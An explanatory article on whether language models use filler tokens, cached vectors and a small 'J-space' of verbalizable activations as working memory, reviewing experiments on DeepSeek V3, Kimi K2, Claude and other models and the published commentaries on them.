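Filler tokens test the improvised-memory hypothesis more directly than ordinary programs do. In the example program, the model doesn't have the whole text until it reaches `print(x)`, and it has to answer almost immediately afterwards. A row of dots after the program gives the model more positions at which to process the whole text, without adding any information about the answer. If the dots raise accuracy, the model may be storing intermediate results in the vectors at those positions. The dots could also help for other reasons, so researchers have to check what the vectors contain and whether the answer depends on it.

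### More room, but no more layers

Suppose a model has 60 layers and reads 100 dots between the question and the answer. Every layer runs at 100 more positions, so the model does far more computation. But results still move only upward through the layers, so a chain of steps from question to answer has to fit into 60 layers, however many dots there are. The dots can't carry a result back to the first layer the way written steps do, because each dot is the same token whatever the model has computed.

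Extra positions should help most when parts of a task don't depend on one another. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, a model has to find 74 and 6. If it does this at the last position, both lookups share the same attention heads and vector. With filler dots, the model could look up 74 at one dot and 6 at another in parallel, then add them in a higher layer at the answer position.

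Extra positions could also help when the model already has enough layers to work through a chain of steps. The example program has only three steps, so if a 60-layer model gets it wrong, a lack of layers probably isn't the reason. With more positions, the model could store several copies of a value or store different values separately.

### From no benefit to large gains

The first tests found no benefit from empty positions. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with strings of "...", some as long as its longest chain of thought. Accuracy didn't rise on any of eight sets of multiple-choice questions and fell slightly on some. The model had little to gain on most of these sets, though, since even real written reasoning raised accuracy by more than five percentage points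 on only one, a set of algebra problems.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can learn to use filler tokens. That study's small models needed special training on written steps that could run in parallel, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026). Sachin Goyal and colleagues trained models with a special pause token. The pause tokens helped on a range of tests when models had them from the start of training, but gave mixed results when they were added only during fine-tuning.

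In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt found gains from filler in leading models without such training. Counting to 300 before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent on questions that chain three facts. Repeating the problem several times works about as well as filler, according to the follow-up post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The model needs each fact to look up the next, so the gain suggests that it already had enough layers for the chain but often failed to use them well.

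Smaller models can also benefit from empty positions. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports improvements of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science. The best kind and number of tokens differed between models, and more than 64 padding tokens severely lowered accuracy in all but one.

### Dots in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2

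Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They used four tasks in which the intermediate values are known:

- One-fact addition: the atomic number of silicon plus 62, which is 14 + 62 = 76.
- Two-fact addition: the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon.
- Letter position: the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana.
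- Systems of equations: if `bec` is 50 and `cad` is 2`bec` − 21, what is 2`cad` − 29?

The last task is closest to running a program. The model has to go from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, and none of the later numbers appears in the prompt. The prompt also defines unneeded variables, so the model has to follow the right names.

Each prompt contained five solved examples with filler, followed by a question, the filler and the word "Answer". The models had to reply immediately with only the answer.

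| Task | DeepSeek V3 without filler | DeepSeek V3 with filler | Kimi K2 without filler | Kimi K2 with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | 54% | 72% | not reported | not reported |
| Two-fact addition | 21.1% | 24.1% | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Letter position | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Systems of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% | 18.4% | 36.4% |

Kimi K2 was given an easier version of the equations, so its scores on them aren't comparable with DeepSeek V3's. The largest gains came on the task with the longest chain, although filler adds no layers. DeepSeek V3 improved much less on two-fact addition, which seems better suited to parallel work. With counting as filler, 135 of the 1,500 answers on that task changed from wrong to right, but many others must have changed from right to wrong, because the overall gain was small.

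Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler on one-fact addition. Accuracy was about 10 points lower with scrambled numbers or letters, and very long filler stopped helping. Filler placed before the question gave no gain on these tasks, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the question.

Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, also benefited from filler when Brauer and colleagues suppressed that reasoning. Its score on systems of equations rose from 31 to 46 per cent. When the model wrote its own filler, 25 dots raised its score from 28.7 to 39.2 per cent, and counting to 25 raised it to 45.8 per cent.

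### What the dots contain

Without filler, 15.8 per cent of the attention from the position that produces the answer goes directly to the question in layer 40 of DeepSeek V3. With filler dots, the question's share falls to 3 or 4 per cent, while the dots get 13 per cent if there are 10 of them and 18 per cent if there are 100. The dots attend to the question and to earlier dots, so information can travel from the question through the dots to the answer. With or without filler, most of the answer position's attention goes to the instructions and solved examples.

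The logit lens shows intermediate values at the dots. On two-fact addition with ten dots, the first atomic number is clearest at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model answers correctly, the sum appears in the last layers just before the answer. When it answers wrongly, both atomic numbers still appear but the sum doesn't, so the model has retrieved the facts but failed to add them. A newer readout, the Jacobian lens, shows all three values at the same layers and positions.

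For the equations, Brauer and colleagues combined the readouts from every layer and dot into one ranking of numbers. The value of the middle variable, such as the 79, ranked in the top two in 82.1 per cent of the examples DeepSeek V3 answered correctly.

Without filler dots, the early intermediate values appear in lower layers at the answer position and the later ones in higher layers. With dots, the values appear in the same layer order but are spread out over the dots. When the model writes out its steps, each value instead appears just before the model writes it. The dots therefore seem to give the usual single-pass calculation more positions to use, rather than starting a new step each time. Brauer and colleagues made this comparison by eye on one task and don't claim that dots and written steps use different algorithms.

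### Swapping the cached vectors

A readable value at a dot may still have no effect on the answer. To test this, Brauer and colleagues replaced the KV cache entries at the dots with those from a run on another question. Suppose the original question is the atomic number of silicon plus 62 (76), and the other is the atomic number of iron plus 62 (88). After the swap, the question in the text is still about silicon, but the answer position attends to dot entries from the iron run. If the answer depends entirely on those entries, it should be 88.

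On 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the swap raised the second question's answer from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible answers, but the answer reached first place in only 13 per cent of cases. The dots therefore influence the answer but usually don't determine it alone.

The rate is modest partly because of how the test works. The original question stays in the text, and DeepSeek V3 can answer 54 per cent of these questions without any filler, so what the model computes directly at the answer position can outweigh the effect of the swapped dots. The rate rose to 22 per cent in pairs where the model had originally got the first question wrong and the second right.

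The researchers also tested values that the model had to compute. They paired 409 systems of equations that ended in the same arithmetic but had different values for the middle variable. Swapping the dots changed the answer in 34.7 per cent of cases but produced the other system's answer in only 6.4 per cent of all cases. Most of the changed answers were right for neither system. Mixing vectors from two calculations may simply disrupt both.

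Swaps at selected dots give stronger evidence that the model stores different values at different positions. For two-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that shared one element, such as tungsten plus carbon and iron plus carbon. They used 50 dots, which made 53 filler positions when counted with the surrounding formatting.

| Positions swapped | Places the other answer rose | Complete answer swaps |
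|---|---|---|
| All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| The 12 where the lens often found the first number | 65 | 4.4% |
| The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |

The table gives the results when the first element differed. When the second element differed, the 16 positions where the lens often found the second number accounted for 85 per cent of the effect. If swapping vectors had only caused a general disturbance, the effect would have depended more on how many positions the researchers swapped.

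The readings and swaps together are the best evidence so far that a general-purpose model stores intermediate results at earlier positions and uses them later. But a swap moves everything at a dot, including copies of the question and possibly the finished answer, so it can't show that the model retrieved the 79 in particular. A more precise test would change only the part of the vectors that encodes the 79.

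### Gains without access to the question

Other experiments found gains that did not come from storing results. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 kinds of filler, including Fibonacci numbers, animal names and random tokens. It also compared 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on calculations with five to seven nested operations. Results from six of the models show how much the effect of counting from 1 to 100 varied.

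| Model | Nested arithmetic, without and with filler | Multiplication, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6%, 14.1% | 77.0%, 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0%, 9.7% | 69.6%, 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to gain 30 points on nested arithmetic, but this figure is unreliable. When asked to count first, the model wrote out its reasoning in about 90 per cent of its responses. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those responses, and the remaining problems were probably easier. They could prevent Opus 4.5 from writing out its reasoning by supplying the filler and the start of the answer themselves.

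The kind of filler also had unexpected effects. On multiplication, random numbers and the digits of pi made Qwen3-235B worse when the prompt had no solved examples but better when it had ten. In Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals, fruits or colours lowered accuracy from 90.6 per cent to almost zero because the model wrote long texts instead of short answers. If filler only provided empty space, its wording should matter much less. A list of animals may also prompt the model to continue it, which would interfere with the calculation.

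Baherwani and colleagues studied this difference in Qwen3-235B on a third task, counting the variables in a piece of code, where animal names helped much more than Fibonacci numbers. They copied the vectors for the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers. Copying at any tested layer from 0 to 30 recovered over 90 per cent of the difference in accuracy. Copying at layer 60 recovered 40 per cent, and from layer 70 onwards it made the result slightly worse.

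The success at layer 0 is weak evidence of stored results, because the vectors there still mostly represent the tokens themselves. The decline in higher layers is more informative, because it suggests that other positions had already received the relevant information from the filler by then. At layer 75, probes also identified the right answer more often from the average vector of the animal names (70.0 per cent of the time) than from that of the Fibonacci numbers (54.7 per cent). Guessing would give 20 per cent.

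The clearest evidence against a working-memory explanation comes from blocking attention. On multiplication without solved examples, counting raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 per cent. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7 per cent. The model could not have used those positions to work on the numbers, because they had no access to the question.

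The filler could still affect how the answer position divides its attention, move the answer further from the question, or cue a certain kind of answer. With ten solved examples, the gain also remained when random-number filler couldn't attend to the final question. However, these gains are only a few points, and they come from a model that benefits much less from filler than DeepSeek V3 does on equations. Brauer and colleagues don't report this test for DeepSeek V3. If its dots store results, most of its 30-point gain should disappear when the dots can't attend to the question.

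### A shift in activations

A model can't work on a question at token positions that come before it, because the computation at each position can't use later tokens. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, nevertheless found that six models scored higher on mathematics problems when rows of slashes came before the question. The gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points on MATH-500 and from 0.2 to 5.2 points on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

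Shi and colleagues explain this by how attention averages values. Each token in the question gives a little of its attention to the slashes, which leaves less for the rest of the text. Because the slashes all have nearly the same value vector, they add roughly the same thing to every result:

$$o_{\text{new}}=\lambda\,o+b$$

*o* is what attention would have returned without the slashes, λ is the share of attention left for the other text, and *b* is the contribution of the slashes. If the slashes take 10 per cent of the attention, λ is 0.9. The changed attention output then passes into the first layer's MLP, where fewer neurons have values close to zero. Shi and colleagues suggest that this change strengthens weak signals at digits, operators and other tokens that matter for reasoning.

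Shi and colleagues tested this explanation by pushing near-zero values in the MLP outwards directly, without adding any tokens, and report similar gains. The slashes therefore don't need to store anything to have an effect. But this explanation doesn't fit the larger gains from filler after a question. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 8.9 points on multiplication when the word "pause", repeated many times, came after the question, but only 1.6 when it came before. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 gained nothing from filler before the question. A general shift in activations may explain small improvements like those Shi and colleagues measured, but the larger ones seem to need positions that can attend to the question.

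### Partial products at earlier positions

A small model that multiplies shows more exactly how positions can serve as scratch space. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used a method called implicit chain of thought to train a two-layer transformer, with four attention heads per layer, to multiply four-digit numbers. The training examples at first included written steps, as in ordinary chain of thought. After each pass through the data, they removed eight tokens of these steps, until only the question and the answer were left.

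The resulting model solved 100 per cent of new problems. A model of the same size that never saw the written steps solved about 1 per cent, as did a larger one with 12 layers.

To multiply 12 × 34, for example, the model writes the digits in reverse order, starting with the units, so it can work out each carry before it needs it.

| Digit of the answer | Products needed | Total with carry | Digit written | Carry |
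|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 1 × 4 = 4 and 2 × 3 = 6 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 408. In general, if *a*₀ and *b*₀ are the units digits of the two numbers, *a*₁ and *b*₁ the tens digits and so on, the total for digit *k* of the answer is

$$\hat c_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_i b_j+r_{k-1}$$

where *r* is the carry from the digit before. The last digit of this total is the one to write, and the rest is the next carry. The middle digits are the hardest because they combine the most products.

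In the trained model, each head in the first layer attends to just two digits at a given position, one from each number. The position can then hold their product. When the model writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the products it needs. For 12 × 34, the model would store 1 × 4 and 2 × 3 at earlier positions and retrieve both to compute the tens digit.

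The model can store a product of two digits at a position whose own token has nothing to do with that product. In the four-digit problems, the position of the second number's hundreds digit holds the product of the two tens digits as well as a product involving the hundreds digit itself. The model also uses the position of a marker between the question and the answer, and the positions of answer digits it has already written, for storage.

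Probes support this account, since they recovered the running total much more accurately from this model than from the one that failed. The evidence for the separate products is less direct, because it comes mainly from where the heads attend. A head's output at such a position is a mixture of two digit vectors, and a later part of the model must still compute the product from it. Bai and colleagues don't report swapping one stored product for another to see whether the answer changes.

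The failed model had the same number of layers and heads as the successful one, so its failure came from how it was trained. It learned the first two digits and the last digit of the answer early and the third digit later, but it never learned the middle ones. When Bai and colleagues also trained a two-layer model to predict the running total at each digit, it reached 99 per cent accuracy without writing out any steps. A transformer can therefore have enough room for intermediate results and still not learn to use it from questions and answers alone.

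*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication requires a model to connect distant digits only because the problem is written as a single line of text. If the digits' products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication needs only nearby entries, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. A language model normally receives the problem as a line of text, so it still has to use attention to bring the distant digits together.

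## Do models have anything that deserves the name working memory?

Bai and colleagues' small transformer keeps products of digits at earlier positions, but it can use them only to multiply. Human working memory serves many tasks. Someone holding a 7 in mind can double it, say it aloud, compare it with 9 or let it go, and the same limited store can also hold names and chess moves. A language model would have a functional equivalent of working memory if it kept a small, changing set of items that many of its internal processes could use and that instructions could alter.

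Researchers at Anthropic think they have found something close to a working memory in its Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a small part of Claude's internal activity called the J-space. The researchers compare it to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which many specialised processes run separately and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. A working memory needn't fit the whole theory, but it would share some features with the workspace, such as a limited capacity and contents that many processes can use.

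### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so the Anthropic researchers looked for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

They measured how a tiny change to the vector at one position and layer alters the vectors after the last layer, at the same position and at all later ones. The table of these effects is a Jacobian, with one entry for every pair of numbers in the two vectors. They averaged it over many positions in a thousand texts:

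$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here *h* with the indices ℓ and *t* is the vector at position *t* after layer ℓ, and 𝔼 stands for the average. Multiplying a vector by this table estimates what it tends to contribute to the model's final vectors. The model's own output step then turns the result into a ranking of words:

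$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

"Norm" rescales the vector, and *W*_U is the matrix the model then uses to score every token. Without *J*, this is the logit lens, which assumes middle layers use the same format as the last one.

The averaging separates a vector's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one particular text. A direction that represents "week" might raise the score of "seven" in a text containing the question "How many days are in a week?", but it wouldn't in most other texts.

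In tests where the intermediate concepts were known, the Jacobian lens found them more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it often showed the answer at layers where the model was still computing an earlier step.

### From the lens to the J-space

The lens assigns one direction per layer to every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than numbers in the vector, so a mixture of enough of these directions could reproduce almost any vector. The definition of the J-space therefore limits how many may take part. It contains the vectors of the form

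$$a_1v_1+a_2v_2+\dots+a_kv_k,\qquad a_i\ge 0$$

where each *v* is the direction for one token and *k* is usually at most 25. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues chose this limit because, beyond about 25 directions, adding another one typically improved the match no more than adding a random direction did. These mixtures never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's vectors, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

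The lens's readings become meaningful only about 38 per cent of the way up the model's layers. From about 92 per cent upward, they mostly show the next token. The lower layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens may be unable to read them.

### Sums in the middle layers

The clearest example of calculation comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which correctly answered `( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =` with 49. At the last position, the lens showed none of 21, 42 and 49 in the first third of the layers. All three then rose in the ranking together. At about 71 per cent of the depth they began to separate and 21 reached first place, followed by 42 about 8 percentage points later and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching showed that each value affects the calculation at the depth where the lens shows it.

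This order is expected if the model adds, doubles and adds again in successive layers. It also fits the hypothesis that the model does the whole calculation at the last position, which is the alternative to the improvised-memory hypothesis. The model might still have a copy of the 21 at the closing bracket, the first point in the text where the 21 can be calculated.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The researchers read the vector in the middle of "crookedly". Lower layers showed "arithmetic" and "math", followed by "nine" and then "seven" in higher layers. The last layers showed "edly", the rest of the word to be copied. None of the arithmetic appeared in the output.

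People would probably work out the 7 once and then try to remember it. The order of "nine" and "seven" within a single position suggests that the model may have worked out the 7 again at that position. It can do this because the instruction is still in the text. The experiment shows that a model can calculate one thing while writing another, but it doesn't show that the model carries a finished result from word to word.

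### Swapping one concept for another

A concept could appear in the lens without affecting the answer. To test this, the researchers exchanged the amounts of two J-lens directions in the model's vectors. If *V* holds the two directions and *c* the amount of each in the vector *h*, the new vector is

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

where σ swaps the two amounts. A vector with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", while everything unrelated to these two directions would stay the same.

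Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. After the swap, it answered 6, the number of legs on an ant. Across 50 prompts that require the model to use one unstated fact to reach another, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The prompts tested chains of facts, so these results don't measure how well swaps work in arithmetic.

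Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number of legs. If the direction for "ant" simply contained some of the answer "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Most of a concept's representation lies outside the J-space, so the researchers also tested whether the small part inside it matters more. They trained probes for the intermediate concepts and split each probe into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part typically made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it redirected 61 per cent of the answers. Swapping the rest redirected 28 per cent, and only 6 per cent when the researchers kept the J-space part fixed. So the rest seems to influence these answers mainly by changing what enters the J-space in higher layers.

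### One content, many uses

A working memory should make the same content available for different operations. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", the model changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent to match. Across countries, months, animals and number words, with four operations each, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength.

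Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, which were also only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them inside it in a form that doesn't match the directions for words like "seven". The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models would fit either explanation, since the directions that encode a number's position on several circles need not match the direction for its name.

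Number swaps do work in some tasks. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 three tasks on passages like those in the line-break study, and replaced every character count in the forties with one in the sixties.

| Task | Numbers in the J-space | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text with lines of the same width | Almost none | The line breaks stay where they were |
| Say how many characters a line has | Some | "46" becomes "65" |
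| Give the first letter of that number | Most | "F" becomes "S" |

The model has the count in all three tasks, but the count enters the J-space only when the model must state it or use it for something unusual. How it gets there is unknown. The first-letter task is also good evidence that the model uses a number it never writes down.

### What a model loses without it

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, because removing those would have changed the answer directly. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well at multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy at chaining two facts fell almost to zero when they used the widest band. Its scores for analogies, translation, summaries and decoding a simple cipher fell well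 below those of the intact Haiku 4.5.

The most informative comparison for calculation uses GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Removing the directions hurt the model much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this to the text holding what the J-space would otherwise have to hold, though written steps also let a model correct errors.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, claims that without the J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The GSM8K result doesn't support such a broad claim, because the model could still solve many of the problems in writing.

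Which tasks need the J-space is also hard to predict. The researchers call tasks that don't need it "automatic", by analogy with things people do without deliberate attention. Continuing a Spanish text is automatic, because Sonnet 4.5 kept writing Spanish after they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, although it then named the language as French. But performance on ordinary trivia questions fell when they removed the J-space, even though recalling a single fact seems fairly automatic. They suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't need the J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass it would be true of any model by definition.

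### How much fits

The 25 active directions don't correspond to 25 separate items, because several can describe the same thing. As another measure of capacity, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and counted, at each comma, how many of the words it had already read were among the top 25 in the lens. With unrelated words, the count stayed at about six however long the list became, with only one or two in any single layer. With 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't yet read. The model was apparently representing the category through many of its members.

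When the list changed from animals to colours, a single colour was enough to displace most of the animals from the J-space reading at the latest position. The readings at the earlier commas did not change, and later positions could still attend to the animals in the text. A person may permanently lose an item that drops out of working memory, whereas here the item is missing only from the latest position.

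Holding one thing in the J-space can interfere with another. Models could hold two concepts at the same position, but had difficulty with a multi-step sum while holding an unrelated concept. People similarly slow down or make mistakes when they do two demanding tasks at once.

When given a mixture of two possibilities, the J-space also tends to settle on one. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries. Lower layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38 per cent of the depth the vector lay close to one country or the other. If middle layers also settle on one value when representing numbers, they could prevent small inaccuracies from building up, as writing out tokens does, but this experiment tested only countries.

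The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a number that the tokenizer splits may not appear as a whole. The researchers have tried extending it to longer phrases. The lens also returns a plain list, so for the example program it might show `x`, `y`, 7 and 14 without showing which value belongs to which variable. A working memory for programs needs those bindings, so the evidence for them still has to come from experiments like those on tags and lookbacks.

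### What the commentators made of it

Anthropic invited three commentaries and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of them, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, is by Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. They call the finding a landmark and are particularly struck that the J-space arose through training, without anyone designing it. They take this as a sign that a shared workspace may be a general solution to the problem of flexible thinking.

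Dehaene and Naccache also list differences from the brain. They doubt that the J-space holds 25 items, far more than human working memory can, and suggest that its contents may be best understood as a single "state of mind" with many facets. The brain keeps its workspace active through loops between regions, which a forward pass lacks. They think that the sequence of layers may partly make up for this, as it does in the sum that passes through 21 and 42, and that writing tokens adds another kind of loop.

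At their suggestion, Anthropic tested whether the J-space helps to bridge a delay. It gave the model sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ended with "river", and varied the number of words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the last word harder to predict when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. The J-space may have held "violin" in memory across the gap, or, since the word was still in the text, it may have helped the model to find it again.

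Another of these tests concerns control. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, and then had to name either France or a different country. Removing the direction for "France" in lower J-space layers hardly affected its ability to name France, but when it was supposed to name a different country, it named France about five times as often. A model therefore seems to need a concept in the J-space to suppress it. Its control is imperfect even when the J-space is intact. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that a concept appeared less often when they told models to ignore it than when they told models to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it.

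Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, separate three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for reasoning and report. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, in which the current contents influence what enters next and shared mechanisms pass them on. The strongest is that this stream connects specialised modules, like the workspace in global workspace theory. They find the evidence for the first claim strong and the evidence for the second suggestive but inconclusive. The third goes further beyond the evidence, because nobody has shown that Claude consists of separate modules.

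If arithmetic used one set of representations and rhyming another, with little connection between them, a lens built to find words could still detect both, and they would look like the contents of a single working-memory store. The best evidence against such a separation is that some parts of the network seem to serve the J-space in general. MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small group of attention heads copies J-lens directions from one position to another. Butlin and colleagues want to know whether those heads carry the whole J-space or only pieces of it.

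The commentators disagree more about whether Claude is conscious, but a model can have a functional working memory either way. Dehaene and Naccache think Claude has many of the functional ingredients of consciousness but lacks a body and lasting memories of events. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain whether it has any subjective experience.

### Replication on an open model

Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote the third commentary. He uses "working memory" for the place where a model keeps intermediate values during a forward pass, and argues that something like it has to exist. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2 in steps, a model needs to represent the 7, and the residual stream is the only route from one layer to the next. If many circuits produce a concept and many others use it, it makes sense for all of them to use the same direction. A concept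 that only one circuit reads might not need a shared direction.

Nanda and two junior researchers built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, and consider the core claims replicated, though their results on individual experiments were mixed. Swapping a concept the model was about to name had a weak effect in the expected direction, and the tests of holding a concept in mind while copying were moderately successful. Tests with other languages and misspelled words worked. The arithmetic and rhyming tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in their setup or the weaker model.

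The results for chains of facts also differed in Qwen, where swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may both contain a general "Frenchness", which a model could combine with the idea of a capital city without first identifying the country. In Sonnet 4.5, the difference in depth between the two kinds of swap is evidence against this explanation.

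Brauer and colleagues found support for the arithmetic result in open models when they applied the Jacobian lens to filler dots and found both atomic numbers and their sum. But they looked at values spread over several positions, not at a nested sum within a single position. The evidence for the sequence 21, 42, 49 therefore still comes mainly from Anthropic's experiments with its own model.

### Tests borrowed from psychology

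Other researchers have given language models the tests that psychologists use on people. In an n-back task, participants see letters one at a time and say whether the current letter matches the one *n* places earlier. Gong, Wan and Wang (2023) found in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* that ChatGPT did worse as *n* increased, and concluded that its capacity limit resembled the human one.

The comparison is weak because the model still had all the letters in its context. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) attributes poor scores at least partly to models misunderstanding the *n*-back task or losing track of it. *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (Gong and Zhang, 2024) reports that attention in small transformers trained on the task became more spread out as *n* increased. This suggests that the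 models had trouble selecting the right letter, as with old values of a variable, rather than running out of storage.

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2025) avoids this problem by testing whether models can hold information that appears nowhere in the text. In one game, the model has to think of a number without revealing it. The researchers then ask, in separate copies of the conversation, whether the number is 1, whether it is 2, and so on. If the model has one number in mind, the probabilities of a "yes" should add up to 1, but they generally didn't. In a second game, the model has to imagine an object and answer questions comparing it with other things, and it eventually contradicts itself. In a third, the model has to choose some numbers silently and transform them step by step, and it loses track of them. Huang and colleagues conclude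 that models work out suitable answers when asked instead of keeping hidden states.

### Do the two kinds of evidence conflict?

In most of the J-space experiments, the prompt determines the hidden content. A model that is copying the sentence about the painting can evaluate 3² − 2 again at every position, but it can't recalculate a number it was free to choose. It would have to choose one number at some position, store it in the cached vectors and retrieve it for every later question. Training probably does little to teach this, because a written conversation doesn't show when the other person picked the number.

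In Anthropic's experiment with free choices, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-space just before the answer, and swapping it for "rugby" changed the model's answer. The model might have chosen the sport only at that moment, so this experiment also doesn't show that it had stored a choice earlier.

The model comes closer to holding an unstated choice when it writes rhyming couplets. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, several words before the model wrote it. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word had influenced the one before it. But the model could have worked out the same rhyme again at each word instead of holding on to it.

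Another experiment shows that cached vectors can carry content that is not in the text. The researchers added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to the vectors of the user's message, then asked the model whether it had detected an implanted thought. The model named the right word 54 per cent of the time. This fell to 9 per cent when they switched off the 1 per cent of middle-layer attention heads that best copy J-space contents between positions. The user's message never contained the word, so the model must have retrieved it from the altered vectors.

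The two sets of results are compatible. Models can pass an unstated word to a later position, but Huang and colleagues' games suggest that they don't reliably use this ability to commit to a choice. The studies also tested different models, which could explain some of the difference.

### Comparing the candidates

The J-space, the cached vectors and the written text each provide part of what a working memory does.

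| | J-space at one position | Cached vectors | Written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | About 25 active directions, or about six unrelated words | Grows with every position | As much as fits in the context window |
| Duration | The remaining layers at that position | As long as the position stays in the cache | As long as the text stays in the window |
| Overwriting | Higher layers can put new contents in the foreground | No, but later positions can store new values | No, but the model can write a newer value |
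| Control | Follows instructions, imperfectly | Attention selects what to fetch | The model can state, check and revise results |

The first two columns can overlap, because "J-space" describes the form in which a model represents something, while "cached" describes where the information is stored. A "seven" in the J-space at one position can therefore also end up in the cache. Much of the cache, including grammatical details and probably many numerical ones, is unrelated to the J-space.

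Only the J-space resembles human working memory in that it has a small capacity and new contents displace old ones. In the calculation that leads to 49, 42 replaces 21 at the top of the ranking, much as a new value replaces an old one in a register. However, the vector may still contain 21, and the process ends at the model's last layer.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compare the cached vectors to a proposed form of storage in the human brain. In that proposal, temporary changes in the connections between neurons preserve an item that no neurons are actively representing, until a cue brings it back. They expect language models to rely on this kind of storage far more than people do, because attention can reach any earlier position and the stored vectors don't fade.

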